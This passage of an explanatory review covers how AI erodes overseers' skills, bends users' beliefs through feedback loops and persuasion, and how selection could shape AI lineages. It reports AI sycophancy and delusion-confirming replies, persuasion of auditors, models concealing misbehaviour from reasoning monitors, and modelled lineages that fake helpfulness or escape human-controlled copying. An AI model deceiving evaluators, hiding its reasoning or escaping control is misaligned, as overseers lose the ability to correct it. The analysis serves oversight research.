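Evidence on how often people misjudge themselves in this way is mixed. According to Margondai and colleagues, people often decide what to hand over to a tool based on mistaken beliefs about their own abilities. They also describe a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which people with more confidence in AI reported doing less critical thinking, though a survey can't show which caused the other. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, by contrast, the programmers with AI rated their learning lower and also scored lower on a quiz,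 so they seem to have noticed at least part of what they were missing. Programmers aren't usually quizzed in their everyday work, and they can easily assume they understand code because it works.

### What longer and larger studies add

Two studies from 2026 test people's skills repeatedly. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with simulated AI help available on request, then without it again. People asked for help more when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse in the final test. Because people chose whether to ask, those who found the puzzles hard may have asked more often, although the first test gives some idea of their initial skill.

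*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025 and looks for a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those who also appeared on the rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. Among recent entrants who reached the collegiate contest, a bigger shift towards the pattern went with better results without AI. One explanation is that contests that ban AI select people who use it to add to their practice rather than replace it. But the study is observational and infers AI use from behaviour, so it can't establish that AI slowed anyone down.

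We still don't know whether AI is eroding skills across whole professions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard to find out. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. AI companies' usage records cover millions of people, but they only show the work people did with AI, not what they could do alone.

### Go players who got better

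Professional Go players give the clearest evidence that a superior AI can improve human skill. In 2016 the program AlphaGo defeated one of the world's best players. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). Decision quality had barely changed for decades, but it improved after 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and this novelty was associated with better decisions, so they were probably doing more than memorising the program's moves.

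A before-and-after comparison has the same weakness here as in the Polish clinics. But *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps rule out other causes. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also reports that younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

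The players' games have also become more complicated. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) treat the board as a network of stone groups and contested areas. They use a Go program to estimate how an extra stone at a random point would change who controls each group or area, and give strong links to those whose control changes together. They measure tension as the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths. Tension is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board at once.

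Professional Go players sustained more tension in their games after 2016 than before. But the increase began around 2008, when much weaker programs were appearing, so AlphaGo can't account for all of it. In evenly balanced games, human error rates also climbed steadily through the late middlegame, while engines' error rates appeared to stay low. Players have learned to enter positions that they still handle less well than a machine does.

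The most likely reason Go players improved while the students with GPT Base got worse is that professionals must play their official games without help, and their income depends on the results. Studying with a program gives them more to practise, but they can't use it to avoid practising. They also find out from the program within seconds how good a move was. An endoscopist, by contrast, can keep the software on all day and may never learn which growths she missed.

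Research on calculators is also somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' skills. But students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, whereas they can leave that decision to a language model.

### Practice, first answers and simulators

The doctor could write down her own diagnosis before she sees the AI's. She would then practise on every case, and the hospital would have a running record of her unaided accuracy, which would show any decline she had failed to notice. This takes extra time, and she may put little effort into her first answer when she knows a better one is coming. The method also works less well in some other jobs. An endoscopist can't answer first when software marks growths on live video, and a programmer who wrote all the code before consulting the AI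 would lose most of the benefit of having it.

Another option is to switch the AI off for a share of cases. If the hospital did this for one patient in ten, the doctor at 80 per cent accuracy would make 10 more errors per 1,000 patients than the AI. The hospital could avoid most of that harm by having the AI check those cases afterwards. But unaided practice may not be enough to maintain doctors' skills. In Poland, doctors still did 47 per cent of the recorded examinations without the software after it arrived. If the AI did cause the fall in detection, that much practice did not prevent it.

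Rules against using AI are also hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

Airlines put pilots through regular simulator sessions because engine failures are too rare and too dangerous to practise in the air. A hospital could similarly train doctors on old scans whose diagnoses it has since confirmed, including some that the AI got wrong. Doctors would get immediate feedback and see far more AI errors in an afternoon than in a normal month. If the findings about pilots apply to doctors, the sessions should concentrate on noticing that something is wrong and working out why. Like planted faults in code review, simulations can include only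 the failures that somebody has thought of.

Developers can also design the AI to support learning. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17 per cent, compared with 1.85 per cent for those who got no help. The model is old, but the result shows that AI help need not harm learning. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* likewise reports that an AI mentor can support students' control over their own learning when it is not allowed to give them answers. For working programmers, *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes designing AI-assisted development to bring back incidental learning, which happens while people are doing something else. Anthropic points out that several AI products already have learning modes, but students who just want the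 answer and programmers with a deadline can turn them off.

In *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), the philosopher Benjamin Lange asks how much a person should defer to an AI that is usually right. He argues that she should treat its output as one strong reason among others, partly because this keeps her thinking and slows the loss of expertise. The argument for complete deference is that if the AI is more reliable than she is, mixing in her own reasons will only make her less accurate. Under Lange's approach, she would still defer by default, but would hold back if the case lay outside the AI's tested domain, the AI had shown bias or repeated errors, an equally reliable source disagreed, or she knew something the AI had probably not considered.

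These exceptions are sensible, but recognising them takes expertise, and a doctor who defers in all other cases may get too little practice to spot them. Lange's rule would probably work best together with one of the practice requirements.

### Who pays for practice, and who comes next

Organisations have weak incentives to pay for maintaining their overseers' skills. A clinic with 20 doctors that sets aside 5 per cent of their time for unaided practice would give up the equivalent of one full-time doctor every year. The clinic benefits only if the AI fails in a way that practised doctors would catch, and much of the benefit goes to patients, or to other clinics that later hire those doctors. A rival that skips the practice can see more patients for the same money. Its managers won't see the skills decline, because their records cover only what doctors achieve with the AI's help.

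Aviation avoids this problem because regulators require every airline to provide simulator training, so none can save money by dropping it. Crashes are also public and very expensive. A wrongly refused loan or a missed adenoma is much less visible, which makes it harder to build support for a similar rule. The EU's AI Act will require training for overseers, but that training need not include practice without the AI.

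The supply of future experts may be an even harder problem, since people have traditionally become experts by doing the routine work that AI does best. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with 13 junior software developers. Twelve said they had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, because the AI answered such questions. They still asked about project conventions, business rules and the overall design. Most thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error, a change that few employers would notice in their output. Some had made rules for themselves, such as never using a function without understanding the reason for it. The sample is small, and the developers were judging their own learning.

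A shortage of experts could also take years to appear. In a hypothetical hospital with ten senior radiologists who each spend 20 years in the role, one retires every two years. Training a replacement takes eight years. If the hospital stops taking trainees today, those already in training will fill every vacancy for the next eight years. If it starts recruiting again when the first post goes unfilled, the new trainees will need another eight years to qualify, and by then about four of the ten posts will be empty.

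AI might shorten that training. Younger Go players gained the most from the new programs, and a junior radiologist with a good AI tutor could see more rare cases in a year than her teachers saw in ten. But somebody would have to pay her to read scans that the AI could read more cheaply. Medicine has partly solved this problem because hospitals treat much junior work as training and often receive public money for it. Most software companies have no such arrangement, and a company that trained juniors at its own expense could lose them to a competitor that had trained none.

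## How AI shapes the beliefs and preferences that are used to correct it

An overseer can keep all her skills and still become a worse check on an AI if using it changes what she counts as a good answer. Suppose an AI assistant advises people who have fallen out with their neighbours, sometimes recommending a quiet talk and sometimes a formal complaint. Nobody can look up the right answer, so the developers rely on users' opinions of the advice. If a year with the assistant has made users more inclined to file formal complaints, they will judge its next version by a standard that the assistant helped to form.

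### How the loop works

Developers collect people's judgements, for example by asking which of two answers is better or by counting thumbs-up ratings. They use these to train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the assistant to give answers that the model scores highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that most such data capture short-term preferences, so this training may not serve people's long-term interests. It can also encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Developers now also train on AI-generated examples based on written principles, but human feedback is still central.

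Some people change their minds after reading the assistant's answers. Their next ratings reflect their new views, and the developers train the next version on those ratings, so the assistant and its users' views co-evolve.

Many errors don't last, because something outside this process exposes them. If the assistant gives the wrong time for a train, the traveller misses the train. Advice about neighbours rarely gets such a clear test. A user who complains to a neighbour and loses a friend may conclude that the neighbour was as bad as the assistant said. Developers with full power to retrain the assistant could then study its ratings carefully and still find little to correct.

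An AI that predicts people's preferences more accurately can still change them. Pedreschi and colleagues review a theoretical model in which a recommender with perfect accuracy quickly narrowed its users' interests. Some randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing.

### An illustration of a growing bias

The table below uses invented numbers. At first, people prefer a formal complaint in 54 per cent of disputes, a lean of 4 points from an even split. Each version of the assistant doubles the lean in the judgements its developers trained it on, and its users' preferences then move halfway towards its answers. It is plausible that an assistant would exaggerate the lean to some extent, because one that always gives the more popular answer turns a narrow majority into unanimity.

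| Version | Users before | Assistant | Users after | Gap from current users | Gap from original users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 58% | 56% | 2 points | 4 points |
| 2 | 56% | 62% | 59% | 3 points | 8 points |
| 3 | 59% | 68% | 63.5% | 4.5 points | 14 points |
| 4 | 63.5% | 77% | 70.25% | 6.75 points | 23 points |

Developers who compare version 4 with what its current users think find a gap of less than 7 points. The gap between version 4 and what people thought before they had the assistant is 23 points.

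Each round multiplies the users' lean by 1 + w(k − 1), where k is how strongly the assistant exaggerates the lean and w is how far users move towards the assistant. Here k is 2 and w is 0.5, so the lean grows by half each time. If the assistant reproduced people's views exactly (k = 1), or if nobody changed their mind (w = 0), the lean would stay at 4 points.

### False beliefs and lock-in

Researchers have looked for such loops in the laboratory. Later papers often cite the experiments in Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025). In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) treat this work as evidence that interaction between people and AI can amplify a bias, but they object that the laboratory evidence comes from artificial tasks, such as sorting images into two categories, that are unlike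 everyday uses of AI.

Qiu and colleagues also model mathematically how a feedback loop between users and an AI could entrench a false belief, an outcome they call lock-in. In their model, this can happen even if the AI exaggerates nothing. For example, each user might be trying to estimate how often a formal complaint ends a dispute. She makes her own noisy observations and tells the AI what she believes, and the AI combines all users' beliefs and reports the result. She then treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly reflects her own earlier belief. She therefore counts the same evidence twice and passes her increased confidence back to the AI.

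With one AI and N − 1 users, lock-in occurs when

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own. The left-hand side is the factor by which the weight of an old belief changes on each trip from the users to the AI and back. At 0.9, an old belief falls to about half a per cent of its original weight after 50 trips, and new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. At 1.1, it grows to about 117 times its original weight over the same number of trips. New observations can't outweigh it, so people's early errors become permanent.

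With 100 users, weights of just over 0.1 on each side are enough to cross the threshold. It is this low because the model adds up the users' beliefs as separate pieces of evidence, so 100 people who each count for a tenth together count for ten. If the AI gave its users a combined weight of 1, however many there were, lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. They also name forces that work against lock-in, including fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data.

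They then simulated the process with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each playing a person with an opinion on a contested topic, such as whether population decline is good for young people. Another copy played an expert authority whose only knowledge was a summary of what the others believed. On all four topics, the group's opinions ended up close to one extreme. The researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and had given them no new evidence about the topic. The result therefore shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but not how often it affects real people.

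Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a year of conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They counted diversity as high if two randomly chosen concepts usually belonged to distant branches. For concepts to do with morality, politics or religion, the trend in diversity bent downwards at all three model updates they could test.

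Over the whole year, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, updates appeared to reduce diversity on all six measures, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. These results also reflect what people typed, and someone can ask about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs.

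### Disempowerment patterns in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, from Anthropic and two other institutions, looked more directly at what happens to users. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might lead her to believe the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or it might draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her position.

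A person's deeper values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as when an assistant confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against him, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two kinds of harm was rarer, but still appeared in at least one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of harm appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

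Signs of actual harm were rarer still. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and, in some cases, acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted in ways that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had written, and then expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the AI.

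The severe rates are also imprecise because Claude classified the cases. More than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a human might have rated some of the "severe" cases moderate. A judge from the same family of models as the assistant may also miss some of the same problems.

User ratings matter most for the feedback loop. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users had actually adopted a distorted belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values or made value judgements that weren't their own, probably because these users often expressed regret. Low ratings therefore gave warning of harm that users noticed, but not of distorted beliefs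 they had adopted.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training would strengthen the pattern. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used a standard preference model to choose among them. Choosing more selectively did not change the share of disempowering answers much. So this preference model didn't amplify the problem, as the raw ratings might suggest it would, but it didn't reliably correct it either.

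Moderate and severe potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. A feedback loop could have caused this rise, but so could a change in who gives ratings or in how willing users are to discuss personal troubles. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

### AI that out-persuades experts

An AI can also change people's judgements because someone has instructed it to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

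| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to research them. Some then had eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they were not significantly more persuasive than before. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

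The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. This fits earlier work, reviewed in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), that found factual detail mattered more than tailoring a message to the individual, though studies of tailoring have had mixed results.

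Factual claims don't have to be accurate to persuade. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People could also barely tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up was 0.05.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the conversation. But an overseer may talk to the same AI every day, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

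The participants were also paid volunteers discussing policy, not auditors deciding whether an AI was safe. An auditor knows she is dealing with an AI and may have tools for checking its claims. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on its auditors. An organisation could reduce this risk by limiting how much the AI may write in reply to an auditor's objections. That would also give her time to check each claim, although it might deprive her of information she needs.

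### Symbiotic cognition

If an AI can influence an overseer before she starts to check it, oversight from outside may come too late. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, therefore argue that people should seek alignment through humans and AI regulating each other, rather than by constraining AI as an external system. They describe the human and the AI as one unit of "symbiotic cognition", in which the two limit each other and divide the work. People set the goals and make the value judgements, while the AI finds patterns and explores alternatives.

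Gutoreva and colleagues base their argument on "System 0", a concept from Massimo Chiriatti and colleagues. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). System 0 is what AI does before conscious deliberation begins, such as selecting the news stories a person will see. An overseer can deliberate only about what reaches her, so she may keep nominal control while the AI shapes how she understands the situation. Traditional theories of supervision assume that she can recover control by paying more attention or adjusting her trust, but Gutoreva and colleagues argue that this won't work if the AI has changed the ways of thinking she would use to supervise it.

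This identifies a real weakness in oversight, but mutual regulation shares it, because someone has to notice when the regulation fails. In the example of the neighbours, users feel well advised and the assistant gets good ratings. They have adapted to each other smoothly, and successful regulation would look the same from inside the pair. A researcher could discover the drift by comparing users with people who had never used the assistant. But she would be outside the pair, and if she could have the assistant retrained or withdrawn, that would be external control. Mutual regulation therefore seems to depend on outside oversight.

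As safeguards, Gutoreva and colleagues propose that designers have the AI justify its answers, show where its information comes from and how uncertain it is, and make it easy to compare different sources. The AI should also prompt users to verify its output when the stakes are high, and let them see what it is focusing on. These measures would help a user check a particular claim, but they would help less with System 0, because a list of sources doesn't show which ones the AI left out, and the prompt to verify comes from the system whose influence is in doubt.

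They also suggest ways to measure how closely a person and an AI have become linked. One is to record how much the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. An outside auditor could track this difference over time, but a rise in agreement would be ambiguous, because people should agree more often with an AI as it improves.

Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated the framework yet, and that there is no direct evidence yet for System 0. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 synthesis to support the claim that well-designed combinations of humans and AI outperform either alone. But on average, the combinations in that synthesis did worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

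### Telling harmful influence from learning

People also change their minds for good reasons. If the assistant tells a user that her council offers free mediation, she may no longer want to make a formal complaint. The AI has changed her preference, but she has lost no control over her decision. Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment from mere changes in behaviour and from deference, which can be appropriate. A developer who treated every change of view as damage would have to preserve whatever people believed before using the AI, including their mistakes.

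One test, endorsement on reflection, is whether the person still accepts the change after thinking it over, ideally with full knowledge of how it came about. This test suits questions of value, which the person has the best claim to decide. The regret that some Claude users expressed is a rough sign that a change did not pass. But most users who had adopted distorted beliefs kept them. People reflect using the beliefs they have, so the test can fail when the AI has changed those beliefs.

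Access to independent sources is a better test for questions of fact. The user could ask the council how earlier complaints had ended, or talk to people who hadn't consulted the assistant. This evidence doesn't include her own earlier opinion, so she doesn't count that opinion twice. But it can't settle how much a friendly relationship with a neighbour is worth. Independent sources also become harder to find as more people use the same few assistants, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI already writes a growing share of social media posts.

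A fall in the diversity of views across a population can reveal a problem that no individual would notice, and Qiu and colleagues use it as an early sign of lock-in. But diversity also falls when people learn the truth, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun, so a fall is not always a problem. Diversity can also stay high while people are misled in different ways. For example, Qiu and colleagues argue that personalised assistants would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

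A further test is whether the AI's influence in the persuasion experiments depends on the truth of what it says. If accurate and inaccurate claims change minds equally, people aren't learning from the claims, even when they happen to reach the right conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the two kinds of claim were about equally associated with persuasion. But they did not assign accurate and inaccurate claims at random, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison between AI and humans.

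A developer could treat falling diversity as a warning, then look for outside evidence on questions of fact and ask people whether they endorse the change on questions of value. This would require the records of recommendations and retraining that Pedreschi and colleagues found missing. They also describe a proposed correction for the predictive-policing simulation. As the software took in reports of crimes that officers had discovered in a district, the correction made it less likely to send them back there. Developers of an assistant could similarly give less weight to ratings that its earlier advice probably influenced.

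The developers could also ask users to rate advice again months later, and keep a group of raters who had never used the assistant. In the illustration, if these raters still judged as people did at the start, their ratings would reveal the full 23-point gap. The developers would know that users' judgements had changed, but would still have to find out whether the users had learned something the other raters had not.

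## Evolutionary models of people and AI systems that depend on each other

Users' ratings change how an AI system behaves. What people buy and fund also changes AI over time, because it determines how many copies of each system exist. Suppose a company offers two versions of an assistant, and customers stay subscribed to one longer than the other. The company will run more copies of that version and build the next one from it. After several rounds, the traits that kept customers paying will be common, even if nobody at the company knows what they are.

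In biology, selection requires variants that pass on their differences and leave different numbers of copies. Training produces variants of an AI system, deployment produces the copies, and the variants compete for a limited amount of computing power. Like grass, they can undergo selection without intending to reproduce.

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they depend on people to exist. Researchers have recently used evolutionary models to examine when that reasoning holds, and found that dependence alone is not enough to ensure kind treatment.

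### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" cases, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" cases, in which selection comes from an open environment and people gradually lose control. A dairy farmer who decides which cows have calves is a breeder. The rats in her barn evolve too, but she doesn't choose which rats breed, and the traits that help them spread may harm the farm. Müller and colleagues draw on decades of experiments with digital organisms. In those experiments, selfish replication reliably led to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

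Commercial AI is mostly a breeder case, because companies choose which models to train and run. A model that anyone can download, modify and share doesn't fit either case neatly, because people still decide to make each copy but nobody controls the whole population. Rana and Singh argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (2026) that regulators will find the distinction hard to use until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

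Breeding can also go wrong. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) point out in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves in tests, which may never trigger a rare catastrophic failure.

### Helpfulness as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) works out when selection would favour AI systems that help people, even though helping slows the systems' growth. It models lineages, which are groups of AI copies with the same inherited behaviour, such as a model family. Each copy either helps people or is "self-directed", meaning it puts all its resources into making more copies.

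Imagine a lineage of weather-forecasting systems whose earnings pay for more copies. The helpful copies spend part of their earnings on free flood warnings. The model needs four numbers:

- The cost of helping, c, is the share of its resources that a helpful copy gives up in a normal cycle of training and deployment.
- The shock probability, p, is the chance in each cycle of a failure that hits every copy at once, such as a faulty update.
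- The accuracy, s, is the probability that people repair a helpful copy after a shock. They repair a self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so r = 2s − 1 measures how strongly they favour the helpful ones.
- The AI's own recovery capacity, k, is how much a copy can restore without people, as a fraction of what a human repair restores.

Let c = 0.2, p = 0.1, s = 0.9 and k = 0.1. Suppose that in a normal cycle each self-directed copy leaves 1.5 copies and each helpful copy leaves 1.2. Suppose also that a human repair after a shock restores one copy. A shock then leaves an average of 1 copy for each helpful copy (0.9 from human repairs and 0.1 from its own recovery) and 0.2 for each self-directed copy. Here is how three lineages would grow over nine normal cycles and one shock.

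| Share of copies that help | Normal cycle | Shock | All ten cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 1.50 | × 0.20 | × 7.7 |
| 27.5% | × 1.42 | × 0.42 | × 9.7 |
| All | × 1.20 | × 1.00 | × 5.2 |

The wholly self-directed lineage grows fastest in nine cycles out of ten but loses four-fifths of its copies in the other one. The mixed lineage ends up larger because growth compounds, so one heavy loss cancels the gains from several good cycles. Helping slows growth a little most of the time but protects the lineage when everything fails together.

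If people give no rewards in normal times, the helpful share that grows fastest in the long run is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)k/r

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which is higher when shocks are common and helping is cheap. The formula then subtracts one amount for the repairs that people mistakenly give to self-directed copies, and another for the lineage's ability to repair itself.

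| Accuracy (s) | Own recovery (k) | Insurance value | Mistaken repairs | Self-repair | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1125 | −0.1125 | 27.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1125 | −0.5625 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1125 | 0 | 38.75% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.675 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

When the AI can't repair itself at all, the share is positive only if s is above about 0.74. So even a completely dependent AI would not evolve to help people if they could tell helpful copies from self-directed ones only 70 per cent of the time.

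Butler's argument fails if people repair copies without regard to how they behaved (s = 0.5). Selection then favours AI that doesn't help people, however much it needs them. The flood warnings may save the engineers who later repair the computers, but those engineers will repair rival lineages too, so a lineage that spends resources on warnings gains no advantage over one that doesn't.

People can strengthen the incentive by also rewarding helpful copies in normal times. In the example, if the copies people favour also received a bonus worth a tenth of their normal growth, the helpful share would rise from 27.5 to about 62 per cent. A bonus of a quarter would make up for all the growth lost by helping, and selection would favour helping in every copy.

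### When AI no longer needs the repairs

When human judgement is 90 per cent accurate, the helpful share falls to zero once k reaches 0.34, long before the AI can repair itself as well as people can repair it. Perfect human judgement would raise that limit only to 0.56.

A lineage could raise k by spending resources on backups and automatic repair. Suppose it starts with no recovery capacity of its own. In the weather example, a helpful copy gives up a fifth of its resources and gains an average of 0.8 extra restored copies after a shock, or 4 per unit of resources. Lo and Zhao show that if backups would restore more than 4 copies per unit, selection favours spending on backups and not helping. The switch is sudden, so helpfulness could look stable while backup technology improved, then lose its advantage when the technology crossed a single threshold.

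Dependence can also weaken without better technology. If a fixed number of people do the repairs and the AI population grows to 3.5 times its size, each copy gets less than a third as much human help as before. That raises k from 0.1 to 0.35, which is enough to end helping. This applies to technicians who replace broken machines one at a time, but not to software patches, because one patch can restore every copy that uses it.

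### Who does the evaluating

Favouring helpful systems takes work because somebody has to find out which forecasters sent useful warnings. If people who check carefully are right 90 per cent of the time, everyone else chooses at random, and k is 0.1, selection favours helping only when more than about 71 per cent of people check carefully.

Yet everyone on the flood plain gets the warnings, including people who never check anything. Careful evaluation is therefore a public good, because the people who do it put in the effort and others share the benefit. Lo and Zhao prove that if careful evaluators get no extra benefit for themselves, selection among people eventually removes both them and the AI's incentive to help. If they do get some extra benefit, the result can depend on how many people evaluate carefully at the start, with evaluation spreading if enough do and dying out if too few do.

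The free-rider problem is real and similar to the one facing the clinic that pays for its doctors' unaided practice while its rivals don't. But Lo and Zhao treat careful evaluation as an inherited trait that becomes more or less common through births, and people can solve free-rider problems much faster than a trait spreads that way. Countries tax everyone to pay for food inspectors, and they could fund AI inspectors the same way.

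### Penalties, pretence and erosion

While people still control how AI systems are copied, they can restrict the ones they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao ask which kinds of system these restrictions would favour if evaluators sometimes make mistakes and if AI systems can also respond in two other ways, by faking helpfulness well enough to pass every evaluation or by escaping, which means copying themselves through channels that people don't control.

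In the example, helping reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking by 15 per cent and escaping by 20 per cent. Evaluators misjudge one in ten of the systems that neither fake nor escape. The table gives each kind of system's growth as a fraction of what it would be without these reductions or any penalties.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Helpful | Faking | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
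| 30% | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

Helpful systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, self-directed systems grow faster. Above it, systems that fake helpfulness grow faster, because occasional mistaken penalties set helpful systems back too much.

This range exists only because faking costs more than helping. If helping cost 20 per cent, as in the weather example, and faking still cost 15, no penalty would make genuine help the fastest-growing behaviour. In practice, faking will often take less effort than helping, since reporting that good warnings were sent is much easier than producing them. Evaluators could make faking harder by checking whether the warnings arrived and were accurate, instead of relying on reports.

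Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. This result came from training rather than competition between lineages, but it supports the concern that penalties can reward concealment.

Successful control may also have no lasting effect. Suppose the restrictions end, people repair all copies alike, and a fully helpful lineage reproduces 5 per cent less per cycle than a self-directed one. After 50 mostly normal cycles, the helpful lineage's size relative to the self-directed one would fall to about 8 per cent of its starting value (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077).

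Erosion can be much slower if people still favour helpful copies to some extent. In three simulated cases, the average helpful share was at least 87 per cent during the first 50 cycles after control ended, although selection favoured shares of only 20, 38 and 48 per cent. The population typically took 600 to 2,200 cycles to get close to those levels. Someone who measured helpfulness soon after control ended could easily conclude that it would last. But Lo and Zhao take a cycle to be three months to a year, so 600 cycles would take at least 150 years. Technology, prices and laws would change many times in that time, while the simulations hold their equivalents constant.

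### Too little helpfulness for people to survive

The share of helping that is best for an AI lineage may not be enough for people. Lo and Zhao write the growth rate of the human population as

γ + Λ[fβ₊ − (1 − f)β₋]

Here γ is how fast the human population would grow without AI, and f is the share of AI activity that is helpful. β₊ is the benefit from helpful activity, β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity, and Λ is people's exposure to AI, which rises as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. If exposure can rise without limit, the human population keeps growing only if f is above β₋/(β₊ + β₋). For example, if helpful activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, more than a third of AI activity has to be helpful.

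In one set of simulations with the same p and c as the weather example, the required share is 32 per cent, which is more than the weather lineage's 27.5 per cent. With accuracy at 90 per cent, the share would be high enough only if k stayed below 0.06, although some helping would survive until k reached 0.34. If AI could also outgrow the human population without any human repairs, the number of people would eventually fall towards zero, even though AI systems would still do some useful things for them.

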